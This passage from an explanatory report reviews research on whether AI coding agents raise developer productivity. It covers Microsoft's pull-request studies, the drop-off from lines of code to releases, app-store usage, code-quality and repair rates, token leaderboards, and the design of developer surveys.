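If the model predicts that a group of users will merge 50 pull requests in a day and they merge 62, the lift for that day is 12 divided by 50, or 24%. Over the 115 days after the rollout, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated an average lift of 24.0%, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Holidays and company-wide events are unlikely to explain it, because they would have affected the comparison groups too. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the figure is an estimate of what a command-line agent adds to older AI tools. It also applies to people who adopted the agents in the first week, and later adopters may gain less.

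The researchers then ran a placebo test, which checks whether a method finds an effect when there should be none. They repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025. The estimated lift was -1.1%, with an interval from -10.6% to 8.6%, so the users had not already been pulling ahead by close to 24%.

The placebo test can't detect a change that began in January. If the teams that adopted agents early also had a product to finish that winter, their output would have risen anyway. The method also assumes that users did not affect non-users. If non-users spent more time reviewing their colleagues' extra pull requests, they may have written less code, and the gap between the groups would overstate the gain.

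The increase lasted through the four months. It was 29.4% in February (interval 17.7% to 44.4%) and 20.0% in March and April (7.4% to 35.9%). Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no statistically distinguishable decline and contrast this with a study of the Cursor code editor in open-source projects, where an early increase faded within months. But the intervals are wide enough to fit either an increase that held steady or one that shrank by a third.

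### Comparing engineers with themselves

The second analysis leaves out the non-users. In a within-person comparison, researchers compare an engineer's output in weeks with the tool to the same engineer's output in weeks without it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues included everyone active enough who used either agent during the four months, and fitted this regression:

log E(Yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + τₜ + β₁D1ᵢₜ + β₂D2ᵢₜ + β₃D3ᵢₜ + β₄D4ᵢₜ + β₅D5ᵢₜ

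Yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that engineer i merges in week t, and E(Yᵢₜ) is its expected value. αᵢ is a constant for each engineer, which covers lasting traits such as skill and role. τₜ is a constant for each week, which covers anything that affects everyone, such as a holiday. D1 equals 1 if the engineer used an agent on exactly one day that week and 0 otherwise. D2, D3 and D4 work the same way for two, three and four days, and D5 covers five or more. All five are 0 in a week without agent use.

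The logarithm of an engineer's expected output is the sum of a term for the person, a term for the week and a term for the days of agent use. Each β converts to a percentage change of 100 × (e^β − 1). For example, a β of about 0.41 means roughly 50% more pull requests than in a week without the tool, whether the engineer normally merges two a week or six.

The estimated increase was 15.0% in weeks with three days of use and 50.1% in weeks with five or more. Busy weeks can explain this pattern, although differences in skill between engineers can't. An engineer who spends all five days building a feature may use the agent daily and merge six pull requests. The next week, the same engineer may take a day off, spend two days in planning meetings, use the agent on the other two and merge three pull requests. The regression would associate the higher output with the agent even if it had contributed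 nothing. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore call the result an association rather than a causal effect, so a company that required everyone to use an agent every day shouldn't expect 50% more pull requests.

The constant for each engineer also does not account for changes in that engineer over time. Engineers in their first year at Microsoft showed a particularly large gain. The researchers had excluded anyone with less than six months at the company, but some of the remaining first-year engineers may still have been learning the job and would have sped up without an agent.

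### Holding coding time constant

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025 and tried to remove the effect of busy weeks. It covered Copilot inside the code editor but not the command-line version, and measured each engineer's weekly use as the sum of suggestions, prompts and accepted suggestions.

Their regression has the same constants for engineers and weeks, plus terms for the hours each engineer spent active in a code editor and in a web browser. It therefore estimates how output differs between weeks of heavy and light Copilot use when the time spent is similar. Simply dividing pull requests by hours would assume that output doubles when hours double, but in Microsoft's data output levelled off as hours rose.

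With coding and browser time held constant, engineers completed 21.0% more pull requests in weeks of low Copilot use than in weeks of no use, 39.4% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in weeks of high use. If Copilot also lets engineers finish the same work in fewer hours, the regression does not capture that benefit, and the full gain could be larger.

Heilman and colleagues then tested seven other ways to account for the pattern.

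| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers use all kinds of AI more in productive weeks | Replace coding use with use of Copilot in Word, Teams and other office software | Almost no pattern; about 3% at the highest level |
| A deadline raises the whole team's output | Count teammates' pull requests instead | Differences of only 1–2% |
| Engineers write more because they review less | Count the reviews they give | Reviews rose as well |
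| A productive spell lasts several weeks | Add Copilot use from the week before or the week after | Neither predicted higher output |
| Engineers split the same work into smaller pull requests | Count small, medium and large pull requests separately | Largest rise, 70%, in those touching seven or more files |
| Engineers choose easier work | Remove pull requests that change only configuration or documentation | The rise grew to 58% |
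| The result depends on how researchers measure use | Count days of use instead of interactions | 54% in weeks with four or more days |

The tests make several explanations much less likely, including a shared team deadline. Busy weeks could still explain the result, because hours in an editor are a rough measure of how much code somebody writes. An engineer who spends an afternoon writing new code will trigger more Copilot suggestions than one who spends it reading old code, and will probably open more pull requests too, whether or not the suggestions help. A week of clear, routine tasks could also raise both numbers. Heilman and colleagues concede that they can't rule out easier tasks or a burst of motivation.

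The test for splitting is weaker when the tool writes much of the code. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents are larger than commits made by humans alone. A pull request that touches more files may contain more useful work, or the tool may have made unnecessary changes.

The last row of the table matters for the command-line study, which measured use only in days. Heilman and colleagues consider days of use largely a proxy for days spent coding. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not control for coding time, so their 50.1% probably includes more of the busy-week effect than the 40.5%.

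Both studies come from Microsoft employees, and Murphy-Hill worked on both, so the second isn't independent support for the first. Microsoft sells AI tools and owns GitHub, which makes Copilot. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose this interest and say that it may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation, although nobody put them under explicit pressure. This interest matters most when they compare the two agents. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and engineers may have used them for different tasks. The researchers suggest that Microsoft may also have adapted Copilot CLI to the way its engineers work. For these reasons, the comparison is poor evidence that another company would do better with Copilot CLI than with Claude Code.

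### The earlier randomized experiments

Random assignment addresses both busy weeks and self-selection, because chance decides who gets the tool. Cui and colleagues analyzed three such experiments from 2022 and 2023, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in all. Each company randomly chose which developers or teams got access to Copilot first. Many people ignored the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore used the random offers to estimate Copilot's effect on developers who adopted it because they were offered it.

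Those developers completed 26.08% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The estimate is imprecise even with thousands of developers, because output varies so much from week to week and many weeks contain no pull requests. Microsoft's experiment also ended early when developers in the control group asked for Copilot. When the three companies are analyzed separately, only Microsoft's estimate for pull requests is clearly above zero.

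Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect by comparing how output changed as developers adopted it, without relying on the random assignment. This gave 7.6% for Microsoft, against 27.4% from the experiment, and 52.7% for Accenture, against 17.9%. Some of the difference may be chance, since the experimental estimates are noisy. But a company that relies on the simpler comparison can't assume that it always overstates or always understates the tool's effect.

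Cui and colleagues' 26% is close to the command-line study's 24% mostly by coincidence. Their experiments compared autocomplete with no AI tool in the editor, while the command-line study tested adding agents to autocomplete and chat. Other experiments found smaller effects. *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024), a randomized trial at a large software company, found that regular use made developers see AI coding tools as more useful and enjoyable, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues list it among the trials with no significant change in merged pull requests.

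Such an experiment would be difficult to repeat now. Heilman and colleagues argue that taking Copilot away from a random group would disrupt work and push people toward other tools, and that the experiment would measure the harm of losing a tool instead of the benefit of having one. METR also considers it very difficult to accurately compare researchers' productivity with and without AI in an experiment. When nearly everybody already uses a tool, estimates from logs may be the best that most companies can get.

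### What a pull request means when an agent writes it

Even a perfect experiment on merged pull requests would only show how many more of them an agent produces. Before agents, a developer had to spend time on each one, so the count had some connection to effort, which agents weaken. In one open-source project that Li and colleagues examined, a developer submitted 164 pull requests with Codex between May 30 and June 3, 2025. People had submitted 176 to the same project over the previous three and a half years.

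The new pull requests differed from the old ones. Li and colleagues found that 9.1% of the Codex pull requests changed the code's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through its branches and loops, compared with 23.3% of the human ones. A change that leaves complexity alone can still be valuable, for instance if it corrects a wrong number in a formula. But the two sets were evidently different mixtures of work, so counting them as equal units exaggerates the change in output.

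Counts per person have a similar problem. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) divided each project's agent-written pull requests by the number of people taking part. Among projects with one or a few people, the three-month total ranged from a handful of pull requests to several hundred. A project may have a high ratio because its members are productive, run many agents at once or split their work into small pull requests, and the ratio alone doesn't show which.

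Counting only merged pull requests excludes some of the worthless ones, provided that someone reviews them before merging. In the popular projects that Li and colleagues studied, accepted Codex pull requests closed after a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for those written by people. The Codex changes may have been easy to check, or the reviewers may not have looked closely. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards small, frequent pull requests and may miss problems such as added complexity.

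Lines of code have lost even more of their meaning. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an interview study of people who build coding agents, describes an organization whose AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. The organization could not put a value on this 45-fold increase. The interviewee who described the increase compared the count to "a canary in a coal mine", a sign that something needs attention, and opposed using it to manage anyone's performance.

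Epoch AI has tried to improve on raw counts by giving larger changes more weight. For each merged pull request in OpenAI's Codex project, it asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce the change without AI. This weighting makes it less rewarding to split up a change, because ten fragments should receive about the same total as the whole. By this measure, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. But the weights depend on the judgment of AI models, and an elaborate feature that nobody needs would still receive a high weight.

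### Tokens as a target

Some companies count tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. A token count measures what an agent consumes, so it is a less direct measure of useful work than a count of pull requests. Token counts can also be very large. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026 that contained 13 million sessions and 95 trillion tokens, or about seven million tokens per session. Developers gave instructions only occasionally, and each instruction set off a long series of model calls and actions, so most of the recorded activity was the agent's.

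OpenAI uses token spending as one sign that agents are changing its research. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at public prices. Token use is informative as a description of adoption, but it becomes much less informative once employees believe that a high total will make them look good.

*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes "Claudeonomics", an employee-built leaderboard at Meta in early 2026. It tracked token use across more than 85,000 staff, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at list prices. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard went down two days after the press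 reported on it, and Meta said the employee had removed it voluntarily.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely, in *The Pulse*, that people near the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work. Some also linked outages to careless AI-generated code. These accounts come from a few unnamed employees, and nobody has published a measure of how much of the 60 trillion tokens was waste. One engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra use because it could train future models on the records. Even so, the case is a clear example of Goodhart's law. A colleague's public ranking was enough to distort behavior without a formal target, at a company that had told staff to expect "AI-driven impact" to count in 2026.

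Amazon had similar trouble. It told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon later closed its own leaderboard, and some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it. One cheated after managers complained that the employee used AI too little.

Microsoft has had a token leaderboard since January 2026, the month the command-line study begins. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about asking an agent questions that the documentation already answered, and about having it build prototypes only to throw them away. The study would count a day spent inflating token use this way as a day of agent use, but the day would produce no pull request, so the agents would look less effective than they are. Pressure to appear productive with AI could also have the opposite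 effect if it led engineers to split their work into more pull requests.

Shopify has kept its token dashboard and reports better results. It no longer calls the dashboard a leaderboard, and it cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day. Its head of engineering uses the count to find the heaviest users and asks them what they are working on, so a person decides whether the work was worthwhile. Judging whether the tokens were worth buying would require a different measure, such as the cost of each accepted change.

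### The case for activity counts

One advantage of activity counts over the measures that might replace them is speed. Logs update daily, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues could estimate the lift for the first week of the rollout as well as for later months. A company deciding whether to renew an expensive contract may not be able to wait to learn how reliable the new code is or whether customers like it.

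Activity logs also cover almost everyone. In the command-line study, they covered enthusiasts, skeptics and people who never answer surveys. The study's survey drew 609 responses from people who had attended an internal event about agents and were probably more enthusiastic than the average engineer. The logs do have gaps, since the study counted only pull requests in Azure DevOps, one of the systems that Microsoft's engineers use.

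Activity logs have their greatest advantage over surveys in estimating cause and effect. The synthetic control needed 461 days of output from before the rollout, which the logs already contained. A company that first surveys its developers after introducing an agent can't go back and ask how they felt a year earlier. Logs also allow checks that are rarely possible with surveys, such as moving the rollout to a false date or testing whether one engineer's use of Copilot predicts a teammate's output. A survey could support a causal estimate if a company ran it regularly or assigned the agent at random, but few companies have years of answers from the same people.

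A log that nobody uses to judge employees is also harder to game than a leaderboard. When researchers study old records, the people recorded had no reason to change their behavior for the study. This protection is weaker if managers were already watching the same number.

Activity counts can therefore be fairly good evidence that agents increase the number of merged pull requests at a company like Microsoft, but they are much weaker evidence of whether those pull requests were worth having. Heilman and colleagues place their own measure within SPACE and conclude that completed pull requests capture only activity and efficiency, not performance, satisfaction or communication.

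## From merged code to reliable, released and used software

Customers get nothing from a merged pull request until the code is in software they use. SPACE's performance dimension covers outcomes such as reliability and customer adoption. Microsoft's engineers merged about 24% more pull requests with command-line agents, but that figure doesn't measure how much more working software the company delivered.

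### How much of the gain reaches a release

Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of AI tools at each layer of the hierarchy from lines of code to releases. They combined public GitHub records with confidential Microsoft data on Copilot use, covering more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They dated each developer's adoption of a tool from its traces, such as the developer's first commit to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts.

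To limit the effect of busy spells, they paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Using the previous year for comparison avoids including developers who now use AI without leaving a public trace.

To check for any remaining effect of busy spells, Demirer and colleagues applied the method to two products without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting increase in commits. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made about 23% more commits, though Docker may have caused some of that increase. The estimated increase from synchronous agents was 109%, so busy spells probably explain only a small part of it.

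The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the three effects and shows output as a multiple of what it would have been without any of the tools.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Cumulative multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 |
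| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | 1.3 |

A company would conclude that AI had multiplied its output by 17 if it counted lines of code, but increased it by about 30% if it counted releases. The release figure excludes asynchronous agents, which could not publish releases themselves.

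The multiples are less precise than they look. Demirer and colleagues estimated the three effects on different groups of developers, so they did not measure the multiple of 2.8 by following developers who adopted all three tools in turn. They also averaged each developer's percentage change, which gives occasional contributors as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined number of commits rises only 11%. This matters because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% from synchronous agents, while the most active quarter gained 62%.

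The release estimate also covers a narrower group of developers. A percentage change requires a starting value above zero, so the estimate excludes anyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, that reduced the sample from 17,346 adopters to 2,800. Some of the decline from commits to releases may therefore come from comparing different developers. Results also varied by tool, with releases rising by 29% among Claude Code adopters, while the estimates for Copilot's synchronous agent (about 1%) and Codex (0%) were not distinguishable from zero.

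A count of releases can also miss improvements. A project that publishes on the first of every month will have 12 releases a year even if each one contains twice as many features. Agents tend to write verbose code, which inflates the number of lines. Both problems exaggerate how much the gain shrinks between lines of code and releases. They are less likely to explain the drop from commits to projects. Demirer and colleagues found that the average commit did not get smaller after adoption, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into more commits.

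Company data also supports this. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, cites records from more than 10,000 developers whose merged pull requests rose by 98% while their organizations' delivery metrics stayed flat.

### Why more code produces only a few more releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each layer combines the output of the layer below with further work. For example, to turn commits into a pull request, someone has to decide which changes belong together and check that they work. If AI increases the number of commits but people have no more time for this work, the number of pull requests will rise by less than the number of commits.

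For a single layer, the model gives this relationship:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which the input from the layer below grows, and G is the resulting growth in the layer's output. θ is the weight of the input from below, between 0 and 1. The remaining weight belongs to the work done at this layer, which the formula holds fixed. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is close to zero, the two inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, just as extra bicycle wheels don't produce more bicycles without extra frames.

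Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. Suppose that the two inputs have equal weights, so θ is 0.5, and that AI multiplies the input from below by 2.5 while human effort stays the same. Since 2.5 to the power of −3 is 0.064, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.064 + 0.5, or 0.532. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.23, so output grows by about 23%.

Increasing the AI's contribution further adds almost nothing. As A grows without limit, A^−3 shrinks to zero and only the 0.5 for human work remains, so output never rises more than 26% above its original level.

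The equal weights are only an example. The weight that best fits the data is about 0.75. At that weight, the same 2.5-fold increase raises a layer's output by about 50%, and no increase, however large, could raise it by more than 59%. The gain shrinks again at every later layer. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and applying the formula five times from there predicts increases of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%). The fit is close, but Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to match these same five measurements.

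Synchronous agents are a better test because the researchers did not use them to fit the model. If these agents only helped people write lines of code, the model would predict about 20% more pull requests and 9% more releases, but the measured increases were 65% and 20%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the agents also help with later stages. In the model, doubling output at a late stage raises releases more than doubling it at an early stage, because less human work remains afterward. A company that wants more releases may therefore gain more from better automated testing than from faster coding.

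The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate. It depends heavily on the steep drop from lines to files, and autocomplete may have caused some of that drop by offering longer code than developers would have typed. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers accept or reject each suggestion, but developers can easily accept code that is longer than necessary. The formula also holds human effort fixed at each layer, whereas people who spend less time writing code can spend more on testing or review. The ceilings of 26% and 59% are therefore too low for a team that reorganizes its work. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and its estimates suggestive.

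### More apps, but no more use

A release may attract no users, so Demirer and colleagues also tracked new software in four online stores. New iPhone and iPad apps in Apple's App Store numbered roughly 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google Play's monthly total fell for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, but that increase began before agents were available. New software on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not accelerate.

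For the first three stores, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Total use did not rise with the number of apps. Between 2024 and 2025, it was roughly stable for Apple and Google and kept declining for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

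The obvious explanation is that many of the additional apps aren't very good. Agents make it easy to publish an app, but the developer still has to test it, polish it and find out what people want. Or the apps may be fine, and customers haven't found them yet.

Slow discovery can't explain the result unless discovery has become slower, because every month's apps had the same three months to attract users. If good apps have always needed a year to become known, the 2024 apps had the same disadvantage as the 2025 apps. A slowdown is plausible, since many more new apps now compete for places in the same search results and recommendations. Demirer and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish this kind of congestion from low quality.

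Later data could help distinguish them. If the apps of 2025 are good but hard to find, their use should eventually catch up with that of earlier apps at the same age. A store could get an answer sooner by displaying a random selection of new apps more prominently. If people keep using those apps, the problem was discovery, but if they quickly delete them, the problem was quality.

We can infer little from this evidence about companies that already have customers. Those customers get a new feature with the next product update, so low use after a few months is a stronger sign that they don't need it. The stores also exclude software that businesses write for their own staff. Neither ratings nor downloads measure how valuable an app is to its users, so an app with eight users could still be worth a lot to them.

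### Complexity and unstable deployments

Demirer and colleagues could only infer software quality from ratings and downloads. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined the code itself. It compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The researchers identified adopters by looking for Cursor's configuration files. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025.

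Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed over time. If the adopters' monthly output rises by 40% while the other projects' output rises by 10%, the method attributes only the 30-percentage-point difference to Cursor. This assumes that the groups would have changed in parallel without Cursor. They followed similar trends in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

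The gain in speed was large but brief. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, then returned to about their old level. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added were 28.6% higher on average, but the change in commits was too small to distinguish from zero.

The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, rose by 30.3%. SonarQube's complexity score, which measures how hard the code's logic is to follow, rose by 41.6%. The share of duplicated code did not change significantly.

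A warning is not necessarily a bug, and larger projects have more warnings. When He and colleagues modelled how speed and quality affected each other from month to month, growth in the amount of code accounted for most of the additional warnings, and Cursor had no significant effect of its own. Cursor still raised complexity by about 9%. Projects with more warnings and greater complexity also added less code the following month, so the early burst of work may have contributed to the later slowdown. But He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, far more than the 9% rise.

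They think it more likely that many developers lost enthusiasm and stopped using the agent. Output remained higher in months when a project's developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, which fits that explanation. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees can. The data ends in August 2025, so the study is weak evidence about how a company's output would change with a current agent. It is better evidence that a count of lines or commits can rise while the code becomes harder to work with.

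DORA's instability metrics, which cover failed deployments, measure failures in use more directly than code complexity does, since more complex code does not always cause them. Based on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* links AI adoption to higher throughput, a reversal from the year before, and to greater instability. DORA suggests that teams have adapted for speed while the systems around them can't yet handle the faster changes safely. Farrag reports that in the 2024 edition, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% decrease in delivery stability.

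These results are self-reported, although DORA's metrics may sound like measurements from a deployment system. DORA, as quoted by the industry analysts at RedMonk (2025), estimates that if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report more instability, but also greater individual effectiveness and better organizational performance. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the survey asked about. A company under pressure to deliver quickly might both adopt AI sooner and deploy more carelessly, in which case the pressure could cause some of the instability.

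### Whether agent-written code needs more repairs

Another way to assess quality is to follow code after it merges. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that fixed problems introduced by earlier ones. They listed every bug fix that touched the same files within 30 days, then had human reviewers and an AI model check whether each fix corrected the earlier change.

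A verified fix followed 3.68% of merged agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones, a difference of about 13 fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The pull requests date from the first half of 2025 or slightly earlier, so the difference may not apply to newer agents.

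The comparison may also exaggerate the difference in quality. Agents made 69.6% of the fixes to their own pull requests. When repairs take this little effort, a team may fix small flaws it would have tolerated in a colleague's code.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They report hazard ratios, which compare how likely agent and human lines are to change at any given moment after merging. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For changes of every kind, the ratio was 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45), so agent lines were not clearly more likely to change. For corrective changes, such as bug fixes, it was 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

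A count of all later changes would not have shown this, because it mixes repairs with new features and routine updates. The evidence on reverts, where a team removes a change entirely, is inconclusive. The ratio of agent to human reverts was 1.42, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54, so teams may have reverted agent code anywhere from about half as often as human code to more than three times as often. Agent commits also introduced 14% more security warnings per line, and 51% more of the most serious kind.

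Other research is more favorable to agents. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 215 projects and found that agent code was not modified sooner than human code. People modified agent lines later than human lines when each pull request had equal weight (hazard ratio 0.83), but the difference was not significant when each line had equal weight.

One paper uses an invented project to explain why weighting matters. The project has 100 human pull requests, one of which adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody changes them again. The share of human code that was soon modified is 91% if counted by line but 1% if counted by pull request.

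In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers tested how much such choices affect the result by analyzing one set of code in 88 ways. They varied, for example, how they followed a line when it moved and whether renaming a variable counted as a change. For code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, almost no combination of choices made it look shorter-lived than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that Devin's code was modified sooner. But lines in one project often change together, and after allowing for that, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, about as many as randomly shuffled labels produced.

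Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes depends on the method used to identify bug fixes. Simple keyword rules agreed with human judgment much less often than AI models did. One rule looked for "auth", as in authentication, but also matched "Co-authored-by", the label that many agents add to their commits. Xia and Miller used keyword rules first and an AI model only for unclear cases, but their classifier agreed closely with a human reviewer on a sample of 100 commits.

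A mistake in the analysis can also produce a striking but false figure. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its results wrongly showed that more than half of all lines were never deleted. The calculation had treated rewritten lines as if they could still be deleted.

Even an accurate survival rate is hard to interpret. A line of code may survive because it works well, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because it is so confusing that developers avoid it. Verified fixes are a better measure of quality, and by that measure the evidence suggests that agents do worse, at least those in use in 2025 and early 2026. A company can compare its own figures with these only if it defines a fix in the same way.

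### Why outcomes are hard to measure and to credit

Outcome measures take time to collect. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues needed 30 days after each merge, and the app-store comparison needed three months after each launch. A company that judged an agent after eight weeks could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In the Cursor study, a two-month trial would have caught almost all of the increase in speed and little of what followed. However, DORA's 2026 report on the return from AI describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

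Failures are also rare, so their numbers vary a lot by chance. At the rates that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, a team that merges 200 pull requests a month would expect about five verified fixes if people wrote all the code and about seven if agents did. Random variation of two or three fixes a month would easily hide the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would need about 2,500 pull requests from people and 2,500 from agents, which would take just over two years. By then, it would probably be using a different agent. Serious outages are even rarer, so a single team can hardly ever use them to compare tools.

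Large companies have enough data to detect smaller effects, but they still have to work out what caused them. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as it adopted AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to undo faulty updates. These safeguards could make Spotify's service more reliable over the next year even if the agents' code is worse. The larger number of changes could also make the service less reliable even if each change is as safe as before.

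It can be unclear who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person had made some in 22%, and a person had made all of them in 6%. Code attributed to people can also include unrecorded AI use, which Xia and Miller expect to make agent and human code look more alike than they are.

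The outcomes that matter most to a business are usually the hardest to credit to an agent. A team can trace a bug fix to a pull request and a release to the changes it contains, but customer adoption also depends on price, marketing, competing products and whether the feature was a good idea. Without a counterfactual, an increase in customer use after a company starts using an agent is only weak evidence that the agent caused it.

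## Satisfaction and self-reported productivity

A company can survey its developers about an agent at any time, while reliability and customer adoption can take months to measure. SPACE calls for at least one perceptual measure, and its satisfaction dimension depends almost entirely on developers' self-reports. Surveys about AI usually also cover how much more productive it makes people, but developers' estimates of this are much less reliable than their reports of how work feels.

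### How a survey turns experience into data

SPACE lists things to measure but doesn't include a questionnaire. Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) found no validated set of questions covering all five dimensions, so they adapted 20 items from earlier research for *The Fast and Spurious*.

An item is a single statement or question with a fixed set of answers. For many items, respondents rate their agreement on a five-point scale, which researchers code from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The items in DORA's *Survey Questions* have seven levels of agreement and cover the last three months.

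Researchers often add up several items to score a dimension, first reversing any item that describes something bad, so that a 4 becomes a 2. Afroz and colleagues use four items for satisfaction and well-being, and a developer who is neutral on all of them scores 12. A developer who agrees that their workload is manageable (4), agrees that they are exhausted (4, reversed to 2), and is neutral about their interest in work and their job security (3 each) would also score 12. A chart of total scores would not show that the second developer is exhausted.

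An agreement score also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A developer who is certain that an agent saves five minutes a day can strongly agree that it makes them more productive, while one who suspects that it saves an hour may only somewhat agree.

A company interested in agents has to distinguish them from other AI tools in its surveys. The questionnaire in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) uses "AI tools" for anything that runs on a large language model, including autocomplete and chat, and has a separate question about agents that act across a codebase over multiple steps. Without that question, a developer who likes autocomplete and one who runs five agents at once could give the same answer.

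People who respond to a survey may differ from those who don't. For the diary trial at Microsoft, Butler started from a random list of 10,000 engineers, but only 337 completed the first survey and 106 remained in the final analysis. Those 106 were people willing to keep a diary about AI tools. More volunteers like them would have made the results more precise but no more representative.

To measure change, a company has to ask the same people the same questions before and after they get the agent, and it needs a comparison group. In Butler's trial, developers who received GitHub Copilot became more confident that they had a unique set of technical skills. Their average rating rose from 4.22 to 4.46, but it also rose from 4.23 to 4.46 among developers without Copilot. A company that surveyed only the Copilot users might have concluded that the tool had raised their confidence.

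### How work feels and how fast it went

Logs cannot disprove a developer's report that work is exhausting. Developers may hide their feelings from a manager or remember a bad month as worse than it was, but nobody else is better placed to know how the work feels to them.

"How much faster did the agent make you?" differs from a question about satisfaction because it has a correct answer that the developer may not know. They would have to remember how long the work took and then estimate how long it would have taken without the agent, which they can't learn from using the agent every day. A survey may put both kinds of question on the same page with the same scale, which makes the answers look equally trustworthy.

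### Two SPACE surveys with different conclusions

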